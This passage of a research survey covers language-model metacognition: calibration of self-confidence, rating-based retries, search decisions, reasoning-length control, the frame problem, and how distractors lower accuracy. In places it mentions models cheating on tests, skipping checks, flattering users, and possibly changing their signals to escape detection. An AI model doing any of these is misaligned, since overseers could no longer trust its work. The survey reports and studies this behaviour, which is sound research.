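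Improving a model's reasoning does not reliably improve its ability to monitor itself. The survey describes one experiment, limited to tasks that manipulate digits, in which long chains of reasoning improved the models' answers but made the models worse at judging them. Larger models tend to monitor themselves better, but the evidence comes mostly from very small models and very large commercial ones.

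Whether the skill carries over from one domain to another matters a great deal for the argument from experts. Liu and colleagues found only early evidence, from a single study, that the same model can monitor itself well in one domain and poorly in another. Two later experiments fit that picture. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on the unusual task of judging which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.119 for Claude Fable 5, and it was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which were more confident when wrong. DeepSeek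 V4 rated nearly everything close to 88, so its ratings carried almost no information about individual answers.

The experiments used different models and measures, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, anyone who wants to use a model's ratings to direct its work should first test those ratings on that kind of work.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training can improve monitoring, but what models learn from it depends on the question. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. Because the models answered without a chain of reasoning, the team could define accuracy on a question exactly, as the probability the model assigned to the right option. They tested the models on topics not in the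 training data.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, predictions taken from the models' internal activity had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first came from asking the models for a number.

The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data. The arithmetic topics were all similar to one another, and one model's predictions on them, those of Qwen3.5-9B, had a 0.99 correlation with its accuracy. The medical topics differed more, and there the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Consistency measures how strongly a model favours one option over the others, whether or not that option is right.

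This difference explains why the trained models miss confident errors. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 on the 0-to-1 scale that Yax and colleagues used, whichever option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right, but 0.01 if it is wrong. A prediction based on consistency is high in both cases, so it signals a likely error only when the model's answers vary. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, although its true accuracy on many of them was close to zero because it reliably chose the same wrong option.

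Consistency is a property of the model's own output, so a model can estimate it for any question, but accuracy also depends on the facts. A model can learn how often it is right about, say, subtraction from its record on similar problems, but that record is little help in estimating its accuracy in ophthalmology. In line with this, the models learned to track consistency early in training and on every dataset, but learned to track accuracy later and only on questions similar to those they had practised on. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model may be unable to detect errors it makes with high consistency, since it can absorb a false belief from its training text as firmly as a true one.

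The models were small, with roughly three to nine billion parameters, and a chain of reasoning might expose some confident errors by leading to a contradiction. But asking again often fails with stronger monitoring too. Meyer and colleagues had their two models answer each trivia question three more times. For four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all three extra answers repeated the error.

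### Turning ratings into retries

Even a good estimate of success helps only if it affects what the model does next. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine models that rated their chance of success before and after attempting each problem. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for more or less time on problems they had rated as doubtful.

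The team then built a harness that acts on the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates its chances of solving a problem before working on it, then attempts the problem and rates its answer. A small learned rule uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or try again, for up to four attempts. On each new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, their ratings and the reasons for any doubt, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate model call compares them and picks one. The team fitted the rule on 100 problems that were not in the tests and left the model unchanged.

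They tested the harness on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Prompt the model to keep thinking | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Have the model criticise and revise its answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Combine four attempts | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Retry according to the ratings | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

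The harness cost about $5.70 for each right answer it added over a single attempt, while combining four attempts cost about $21. Most of the gain came from problems that the model had rated as doubtful. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% where confidence in the first answer was low and from 36% to 55% where it was medium, but fell from 67% to 64% where it was high. A third of the high-confidence first answers were wrong, and a rule based on ratings seldom revisits such answers.

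How much the ratings themselves contributed is less clear. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the full harness scored 47.0%, and a version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7%. A difference that small could easily be chance. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra attempts, from telling the model what it had doubted, and from comparing the results at the end.

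The ratings varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem, so they could help identify which problems needed more work but not which attempt to trust. Of the nine models, only Sonnet 4.6 passed all of the team's tests of calibration and sensitivity. For Gemma 4, the ratings given before solving were barely better than chance. The result shows that a harness can use one model's ratings to allocate its budget better, though the model did not learn this control, which came from an outside rule.

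### Learning when to search for information

Trying again cannot supply a fact that the model lacks, and the model may repeat a mistake. A search can help in both cases, but unnecessary searches take time and money and may bring in misleading material.

Early training for search used the same kind of reward as training for reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes Search-R1, a method that lets a model alternate between reasoning and search queries and rewards it only if its final answer exactly matches the known one. This reward is a poor guide to individual decisions because a model sometimes guesses correctly without searching, and a useful search earns nothing if the model makes a mistake later. More recent methods therefore also give credit for each search.

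One such method, from October 2026, judges each decision by how reliable the model's conclusions are at that point. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, begin by removing the conclusion that the model drew at a given step and having it write new ones. They measure how probable the model finds the words of these conclusions, and convert the result into an expected accuracy using a curve fitted beforehand on 50,000 examples. This expected accuracy is the reliability, *R*. The score then depends on what the model did:

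- score for going on without a search = *R* − a fixed reference value
- score for a search = *R* with the retrieved passages − *R* without them

Suppose the reference value is 0.6. A model that continues without searching scores 0.25 if its reliability is 0.85, but −0.2 if its reliability is 0.4. A search that raises reliability from 0.4 to 0.75 scores 0.35. A search that raises it from 0.9 to 0.91 scores only 0.01, whereas continuing without searching would have scored 0.3. Training averages these scores over all the steps and adds a fifth of the average to a reward that depends mostly on the final answer.

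Sun and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters and tested it on seven sets of questions. It answered 69.3% correctly, compared with 67.2% for the strongest earlier method, HiPRAG, which treats a search as redundant if the model could reach the same conclusion without it. The new model searched 20.9% less often than HiPRAG on questions that need one fact, but 6.6% more often on questions that need several linked facts. One such question required identifying a French singer and then naming his father. The new model searched once for each fact, while HiPRAG put everything into one query and named another musician's father.

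In tests on a smaller model, using both scores gave the highest accuracy, 65.9%, compared with 63.4% with only the score for going on, 62.3% with only the score for searches, and 61.2% with neither. Accuracy fell to 61.9% when the team used the raw probabilities without converting them to expected accuracy. The extra measurements made each training step 14.6% slower, but they are not needed after training.

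The results of Yax and colleagues imply a weakness in the method. It estimates reliability from the model's own probabilities, so a false belief looks reliable if the model assigns it a high probability, and the model gets credit for not checking it. If a search finds evidence against the belief and the model becomes less certain, the search gets a negative score. The reward for a correct final answer counteracts this only when the search eventually leads to the right answer.

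Commercial products already make such decisions, with mixed results. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five of them 200 questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from two days in November 2025, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as the team could tell, the models' training data ended before those dates. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 1% of those about well-known facts.

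Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right on 38 of the 39 where it did. On 90 of the 152 questions where it did not search, it chose the option "not enough information". It may have had some sign that it lacked the fact and still not searched for it, which would resemble the gap between rating and effort that Cao and colleagues found. Or it may just choose that option often.

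Part of this apparent judgement is a response to wording. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", and almost none of the other questions did. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of the news questions with such a cue, but on 77% to 82% of those without one. The study is small and has technical flaws, which Pathirage and Srijomkwan describe in detail. For example, a faulty indicator made Gemini's searches impossible to count, and GPT-5 mini never received the instruction to search sparingly that the other models were given. The products are also more than a year old. But the effect of wording matters for any test of this skill, because a model can appear to recognise the limits of its knowledge when it is partly recognising the style of a question.

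### How long to reason

A model must also decide when to stop within a single chain of reasoning. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes overthinking and underthinking as the two ways to misjudge the value of further computation. A model overthinks when it continues after that value is no longer positive, and underthinks when it stops while the value is still positive.

A model that stops reasoning too early can miss problems it would otherwise solve. In one set of tests, Qwen3-8B solved 63.3% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, when it reasoned normally, but only 23.3% when it had to skip its reasoning. On an easier set of problems, skipping the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 92.2% to 87.4% and used 70% fewer tokens. A model that reasons for too long wastes tokens and may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

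MetaCtrl is a separate model with four billion parameters that supervises a reasoning model. At the end of a paragraph, it reads the problem and the reasoning so far and chooses one of four actions. It can let the reasoning continue unchanged, or it can add a short piece of text to the chain to make the reasoning model write more concisely, skip to the necessary steps, or conclude. RL trains MetaCtrl and leaves the reasoning model unchanged.

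The reward prioritizes correctness over brevity. A wrong answer scores −1 regardless of length, while a correct one scores 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5, depending on how short it is compared with the other correct solutions to the same problem. If three correct solutions have 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they score 1.5, 1.25 and 1.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Reduction in tokens |
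|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (used in training) | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 54% |

The figures are averages over four sets of mathematics and science problems, one of which differs between the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. The controller was trained only with the first model, so some of what it learned carried over to others. This is better evidence of transfer than most work on confidence offers, although all four models are fairly small and reason in similar ways.

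Before training, the controller mostly chose a more concise style, whatever the problem. On the hardest problems in one set, it let the reasoning continue in 0.6% of its decisions before training and 77.2% after. Larger general models did worse as controllers. With GPT-5.6 Luna in that role, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, whereas MetaCtrl raised it to 56.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so MetaCtrl's improvement amounts to two more correct answers. The larger models had not been trained for the job and cut short too many chains of reasoning that were still needed, so the ability to solve problems evidently does not guarantee good judgment about when another model should stop.

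The results are sensitive to the size of the bonus. With these rewards, a controller that switches from the longest correct solutions to the shortest can lose a fifth of its right answers and still break even on reward. If the maximum bonus is 1 instead of 0.5, it can lose a third. When Wen and colleagues trained a controller with the larger bonus, accuracy on the AIME fell to 30.7%, well below that of the model on its own.

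Other developers build the control into the reasoning model and let the user adjust it. Raschka (2026) notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, has about five or six effort settings. The AI company Thinking Machines offers a continuous scale from 0 to just below 1 for its model Inkling. The feature's documentation, *Thinking effort*, warns that a higher value usually encourages more reasoning but does not guarantee a longer or more accurate response.

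An effort setting lets the user and the model share the decision about when to stop. The user usually knows better how much a right answer is worth, while the model has more information about how hard the problem is once it has started working. With a fixed number of tokens, the user would have to judge the difficulty in advance. *E1* describes a training method that avoids this by putting a relative effort level in the prompt. At the highest level, the model adapts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem.

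*Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports that models trained with a penalty for length became more prone to laziness and shortcuts, though the experiments found no critically bad effects. This risk is foreseeable, because a model that has learned to skip useless steps can look much like one that has learned to skip checks.

### Plausible mistakes and alignment

Seth Herd, who researched the brain mechanisms of decision-making and now writes about AI, argues that better metacognition could make AI systems safer as well as more capable, because it could help with alignment, the problem of making them reliably act as people intend. Herd claims that people manage their thinking mostly through automatic habits, such as pausing to double-check a result, which they rarely notice or write down. A model trained on text would therefore learn these habits later and less well than grammar or facts.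 It would produce "slop", polished and plausible work that contains mistakes, and would agree too readily with its users.

Herd expects this to matter because AI companies plan to use their models for alignment research. If the models get better at complex reasoning but not at catching their own errors, researchers may accept a convincing but mistaken argument that a dangerous system is safe. Herd thinks disaster is more likely to come about this way than through a system that deliberately deceives its makers. A model with better metacognition could read hundreds of papers, work out which arguments actually answer one another, and find the real disagreements.

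The second benefit would be more consistent behaviour. A coding model about to cheat on a test of its program might first check whether this conflicts with its instructions, as a person may think twice before acting in anger. Herd accepts that such checks would not give a system good values, and would make a system with bad values pursue them more consistently. They would also speed up AI progress. Herd thinks the benefits probably outweigh the risks, but admits that nobody can know this and that even a small acceleration could be disastrous.

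The experiments in this section partly support the argument. Cao and colleagues found useful doubts in Claude Sonnet 4.6 that did not affect how hard it worked, and a fairly simple harness put them to use. But Herd worries most about convincing mistakes. If Yax and colleagues are right, a model may be as confident in these as in its correct beliefs, so making better use of its doubts would not correct them. Checks against outside evidence would then matter more.

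Some readers of Herd's argument have objected that plausible mistakes come partly from incentives. When people reward the answers they like, they encourage a model to produce pleasing work, and better control over its reasoning could help it do so. On this view, better metacognition would reduce errors a lot in programming, where tests expose them, but only slightly in conversation. Herd agrees that this cause of flattery would remain, but replies that companies using AI to do people's jobs will have a reason to train for accuracy because they need correct answers more than pleasant ones.

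Liu and colleagues also warn that a system better able to monitor and regulate its own processing might change its outputs or internal signals to escape detection, which would make oversight harder. Another critic points out that AI already advances mathematics and science with far less metacognition than a person of similar ability would have, and asks how far developers could go by training for capability while deliberately keeping self-monitoring weak. Herd doubts that such a system could go much beyond human level without working out most of what matters about itself.

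## Recognising what is relevant and ignoring the rest

A search for missing information usually returns more text than the task needs, and long conversations and tools add more. Text that does not help with the task is called a distractor, and some distractors also mislead. A model with perfect judgement would use the helpful parts and answer as if the rest were absent. Since the 1980s, some philosophers have argued that no computer program can do this in general. Experiments published in 2026 measure how far language models fall short and how much training helps.

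### The frame problem

The philosophical argument grew out of a technical difficulty that the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a program to use logic to deduce the results of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with two rules. Painting an object changes its colour, and moving it changes its position. Suppose someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because nothing in the rules prevents a move from changing an object's colour.

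The obvious remedy is to add a rule, called a frame axiom, for each thing that an action leaves unchanged. Most actions leave most things unchanged, so a world with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* of these rules. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is close to 100,000 rules, nearly all of them trivial. When McCarthy and Hayes described a telephone call in logic, they had to add the assumption that people who have a telephone still have it after looking up a number.

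A programmer would rather state once that things stay the same unless something changes them. This rule has endless exceptions, such as an object changing colour when it is moved into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Logicians therefore developed systems that can withdraw a conclusion when an exception turns up. The technical problem is now more or less solved.

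### From logic to relevance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the name for a much broader problem in *Cognitive Wheels* and introduced it with three imaginary robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had that fact in its memory but did not work out that the bomb would come out with the wagon. The designers make the second robot deduce every side effect of its plan, and the bomb explodes soon after the robot proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore until the bomb explodes.

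A test of relevance is therefore no use if the robot has to apply it to every fact. Dennett concludes that an intelligent system must ignore most of what it knows without examining it first. Better knowledge would not solve the problem, because a robot could have the exact probability of every effect of its action, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon, and still not find that number in time. The bomb's position matters in the theory of the value of computation because it would change the decision, but the theory offers no quick way to pick out such facts.

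Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, argued that nobody can limit in advance what might be relevant, because anything a person knows could turn out to bear on anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if its job is to make tea, or that the shelf under the cup is now clear if its job is to clean the cupboard. Relevance depends on the context, and the robot can recognise the context only by picking out its relevant features. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, expected this to lead to an endless regress of contexts.

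The problem is to explain how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins, out of everything in its memory, are relevant to its task. The size of the memory is not the obstacle, since a search engine can find every page that mentions both in a fraction of a second.

Some philosophers doubt that all this belongs under one name. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the broader objections to computer models of the mind as only superficially related. The version that matters for learned judgement is in Wheeler (2008), *Cognition in Context*, which treats the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how any system can respond to relevance by purely natural means when relevance depends on context.

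### The argument that no algorithm can do it

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that living things work out what is relevant in a way that no algorithm can fully capture. They contrast small worlds, where every problem is well defined from the start, with the large world that organisms live in, where clear signals are rare and new situations keep arising. In their view, an organism has to turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one before it can calculate anything, whereas an algorithm only works on problems that someone has already defined for it.

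They give several reasons why no algorithm could take over this first step. Nobody can list every feature that might matter, partly because there are endless ways to divide up the world. Relevant features also have no property in common, just as no single trait makes an animal fit in every environment. Even which properties of water matter depends on the animal, since water behaves like thick syrup to a microscopic paramecium and like a thin fluid to a porpoise. A program that treats finding relevant features as a search problem first has to determine where to search, which is another problem of the same kind. Rules of thumb do not help, because the program has to identify the kind of situation it is in before it can choose a rule.

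Jaeger and colleagues also connect relevance with having something at stake. An organism must keep itself alive, so some outcomes are good or bad for it, and features of the world matter because they help or hinder its goals. A program trained by reinforcement learning gets its goal from outside, and Jaeger and colleagues conclude that algorithms never encounter the problem of relevance.

Jaeger and colleagues' argument is strongest against a complete formal theory of relevance, and they compare it to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. They accept that an algorithm could superficially mimic what organisms do. Good enough mimicry would satisfy someone who wants a proof or a working program.

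A system can also avoid the regress without being alive. The regress arises only if the system has to calculate what is relevant before every other calculation. A trained network does not do this, because training has already shaped how it responds to a situation. Russell and Subramanian similarly avoided the regress of thinking about thinking by letting a designer or a training process choose the rule beforehand. People still choose what the network trains on and what counts as success, as Jaeger and colleagues would reply. For a language model, though, that choice is extremely broad, since the model learns to predict text on almost every subject people write about.

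### A learned and fallible sense of relevance

Another reply is that people do not solve the problem perfectly either. They often fail to foresee what they had all the information to work out, as beginners at chess do. Dennett gives the example of people who plan how to move a piano and then run into an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suggests that people avoid disaster less by planning well than by remembering other people's mistakes and checking their progress as they go. A machine might also manage with rough judgement and frequent checks.

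Fodor answered that human limits may justify ignoring most facts but do not explain which facts to ignore. Learning provides at least a partial explanation. AlphaZero, for example, learned from its own games which moves were worth examining. Chess, however, is a small domain with a complete list of legal moves.

Language models are a better test, because they have to connect facts from many subjects. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that they are the only AI systems that reason well across a wide range of subjects, and that language itself makes this possible. A sentence describing a scene leaves out most of the detail and keeps what people care about. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while 30 seconds of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5. If Rothschild is right, the people who developed the language and wrote the texts have already selected much of what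 is relevant.

Any learned sense of relevance may fail when an unusual fact matters. Dennett raised this problem for programs that relied on stereotypes of common situations. They did well while events followed the pattern, but when the world "turned perverse" they carried on like insects following a fixed routine. People use stereotypes too, but they also have a deeper understanding they can use when the stereotypes fail.

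An example from McCarthy, retold by Dennett, shows how easily this could happen. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat, and someone suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. That is a silly answer to a puzzle, so a model trained on thousands of such puzzles would learn to ignore bridges, even though a bridge would be vital to real travellers in danger. Dennett's main complaint about older programs was that a designer had to repair them by hand after each failure. Modern systems can learn from their errors during training, but they may still fail to notice when a new situation breaks the pattern.

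In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tested 13 models on a version of the frame problem in the first half of 2025. The prompt listed ten facts about a city, including an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, free ice cream at a shopping mall and mimosa in bloom. The models had to decide which facts affected the route to the library, and then revise the route after a path closed. Several commercial models scored consistently well. But this is weak evidence, because Oka used one scenario with five attempts per model. The prompt also listed all the candidate facts, which removed the part of the problem that worried Fodor.

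A more informative test would hide one unusual but decisive fact among many ordinary ones, in a field unfamiliar to the model, with no hint that it was there. A matching problem would include the same fact where it makes no difference, so a model could not succeed by treating every odd detail as important. If training brought models close to human performance on such pairs, a learned sense of relevance would be good enough in practice. The objection would be much stronger if models kept improving on ordinary problems but not on these, while people did well on both. Neither result would settle Jaeger and colleagues' claims about the nature of thought, because they could describe any success by a machine as mimicry.

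### What distractors do to accuracy

The available measurements cover the easier half of the problem, ignoring material that does not help. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, January 2026) introduced NoisyBench, which combines questions from 11 existing tests of reasoning, answering from documents, tool use and alignment. Alignment here includes social bias and self-preservation. The researchers tested seven models on each question alone and with three kinds of distraction, which were random documents, unrelated chats, and misleading text that resembled the question but did not help answer it. Some of the original tests already included misleading documents. For others, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the misleading text, and a filter removed cases where it gave away the answer or changed the question.

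The table shows the averages for four of the models, all released in 2025.

| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst scores and so make the losses look larger. The losses are still large by the ordinary average. By that measure, misleading text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 80.2 to 57.0, a loss of 29% instead of 38%. The smallest model in the table lost 45% instead of 81%, because a score of 0.8 on one test pulled its harmonic mean down.

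The drops were also very uneven. With misleading text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on competition mathematics fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. On two sets of questions that required linking facts from several documents, its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 and from 87.3 to 37.4, and on a simulated retail service desk it fell from 74.8 to 25.2. One likely reason is that a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can ignore the surrounding text, whereas to answer a question about documents it has to decide which of them to use.

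Lee and colleagues also report that even random text can make models behave in misaligned ways. Their examples do not support this very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with misleading text, but only to 90.0 with random documents.

Larger models did better with distractors, but size alone brought limited gains. Among six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the clearest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion, and the two largest did almost equally well. A system that could retrieve documents and use a calculator did better than the plain reasoning model on clean questions but worse with every kind of distractor. Lee and colleagues suggest that it relied too heavily on what it retrieved and carried early mistakes into later steps.

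Longer reasoning seemed to worsen the effect of misleading text. Lee and colleagues had models answer each question five times and sorted the answers by length. With misleading text, longer answers were less accurate on every test and for every model they examined. On clean questions the results were mixed, and longer answers were more accurate on two of the tests. But a model may write more because it is already confused, so the comparison does not show that stopping it earlier would help.

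These results support the second premise of the argument from experts, that success depends on judging what is relevant. A chess master has to be selective because there is no time to examine everything, but the models did much better without the irrelevant text even though they had room for all of it. The results do not show whether people would be less distracted by the same material, and the leading models of late 2026 are much newer than the ones tested.

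### Reading everything at once

A language model faces a different difficulty from Dennett's robots because it can consult everything in its context. Each time it produces a token, a mechanism called attention assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the model draws more on tokens with higher weights. The model does not have to choose beforehand which passages to read, but it must give irrelevant tokens low enough weights that they do not overwhelm the relevant ones.

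A simplified example shows how adding irrelevant text can reduce the share of weight that relevant tokens receive. Suppose 20 tokens matter, and each has 100 times the weight of an irrelevant token. Among 200 irrelevant tokens, the relevant ones have 2,000 / 2,200 of the total weight, or 91%. Among 12,000 irrelevant tokens, they have 2,000 / 14,000, or 14%. Most of the distractors in NoisyBench are longer than 12,000 tokens. Real models calculate many sets of weights and can learn to concentrate them much more, so the example doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

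Lee and colleagues looked at these attention weights in a small Qwen3 model, using simple problems with irrelevant numbers added. One problem mentions a cat and a dog, then gives a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. When the model answered incorrectly, it had attended far more to the irrelevant part. This fits the explanation, although a model that goes wrong for some other reason might also keep attending to the irrelevant part.

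Accuracy depends on the kinds of distractor in a text as well as its length. When Lee and colleagues mixed several kinds of distractor but kept the total length the same, accuracy fell further than with any one kind. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the lower the accuracy and the longer the reasoning. Resemblance is usually a good clue to relevance, but misleading text can resemble the question without being relevant to it.

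### Unrelated text and missing checks

Irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) placed long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. It tested newer models than NoisyBench did, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 from 2026. With the extracts added, all five models reasoned for less time and were less accurate.

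| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

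Shorter reasoning was not always harmful. The largest reduction, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions after solving an unrelated problem in the same conversation. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so much of the reasoning it left out was evidently unnecessary. On the same questions, however, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy dropped from 78.3% to 57.6% when they came after Shakespeare text. Rodionov and colleagues also examined 30 mathematics problems more closely and found that accuracy dropped mostly on the medium and hard ones.

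The missing reasoning was mostly checks. On an easier set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first possible answer only 12% sooner when text by Shakespeare came before the problem, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter. To separate the effect of the extra text from that of the reasoning itself, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from finished chains of reasoning and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extra text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote the word "Wait" less than half as often.

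The extra text also raised the model's confidence. Qwen3-32B gave its highest rating to 62% of partial solutions when given only the problem, but to 90% of the same solutions when text from Shakespeare came first. This is a serious weakness for any system that uses confidence to decide when to stop or try again, because ratings that are well calibrated on short, clean problems may be much too high in a long working session.

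Qwen3-32B's reasoning mentioned the plays only briefly and correctly dismissed them as irrelevant, but they still changed how the model worked. Recognising what is irrelevant and being unaffected by it are therefore separate abilities, at least in this model.

This seems to conflict with NoisyBench, where distractors that resembled the question made reasoning longer. Both results would make sense if models spend time examining text that looks useful but cut their checks short when given a lot of unrelated text. In Lee and colleagues' data, longer distractors went with slightly shorter answers, which gives this explanation some support.

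### Training models to ignore distractors

Lee and colleagues tried to teach models to use the right material. They built a training set in which a question may come with distractors, a hint, or both, where a hint is a passage of useful background that does not contain the answer. In one version of the training, a model received a reward only for a correct answer. In another, it also had to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its response, and received a further reward if a judge model rated this as matching the hint.

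The extra reward is meant to separate sound answers from lucky ones. Suppose a model makes three attempts at a question, the number used in this training. The first is correct and cites the hint, the second is correct by luck, and the third is wrong. If only the answer counts, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The GRPO formula then gives advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, so training reinforces the lucky attempt as much as the sound one. If citing the hint earns another point, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training no longer reinforces the lucky attempt.

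The table gives the harmonic means with misleading text. "Imitation" means training on written-out answers that include the useful reference.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Imitation | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| RL on answers | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| RL on answers and sources | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

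The reward for answers produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models (6.9 of 8.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 17.1 of 19.3 for the DeepSeek model). The reward for sources added about two points for all three models, which was most of the largest model's small gain. Imitation made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys abilities a model already had.

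Johnson and colleagues proposed rewarding a model's strategy as well as its answer, and the reward for sources comes close to that. Its benefit here is small and somewhat puzzling. It lowered the DeepSeek model's scores on all three sets of questions about documents, where choosing the right source should matter most, in one case from 34.3 to 30.3.

The size of the gains is also uncertain, because the paper reports different scores for untrained models with the same names. With misleading text, Qwen3-4B scored 24.6 in the table comparing methods but 32.7 in the main NoisyBench results, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 41.6 in the table but 35.0 in the main results. If 32.7 is the right starting point for Qwen3-4B, training achieved almost nothing. The table is better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much they differ.

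Rodionov and colleagues used imitation for a narrower purpose, to stop irrelevant text from shortening a model's reasoning. They took a tenth of the examples from the dataset used to train Olmo 3, a small open model, put Shakespeare or unrelated conversations in front of most of them, and trained the model further on the result. It then reasoned for nearly as long with irrelevant text as without it. After 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.8%. After an unrelated conversation of the same length, accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%, even though the model now wrote an average of 2,606 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,611. Accuracy on problems without added text rose from 94.5% to 96.1%, so the conversation now lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 5.4 before the training.

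This training did not cause the damage that Lee and colleagues saw from imitation, perhaps because the examples resembled the model's earlier training data. In both cases, someone knew in advance which text was useful. A developer who adds Shakespeare to a mathematics problem knows that the added text is irrelevant, but making such examples is much harder when nobody yet knows which facts matter.

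### Removing the clutter

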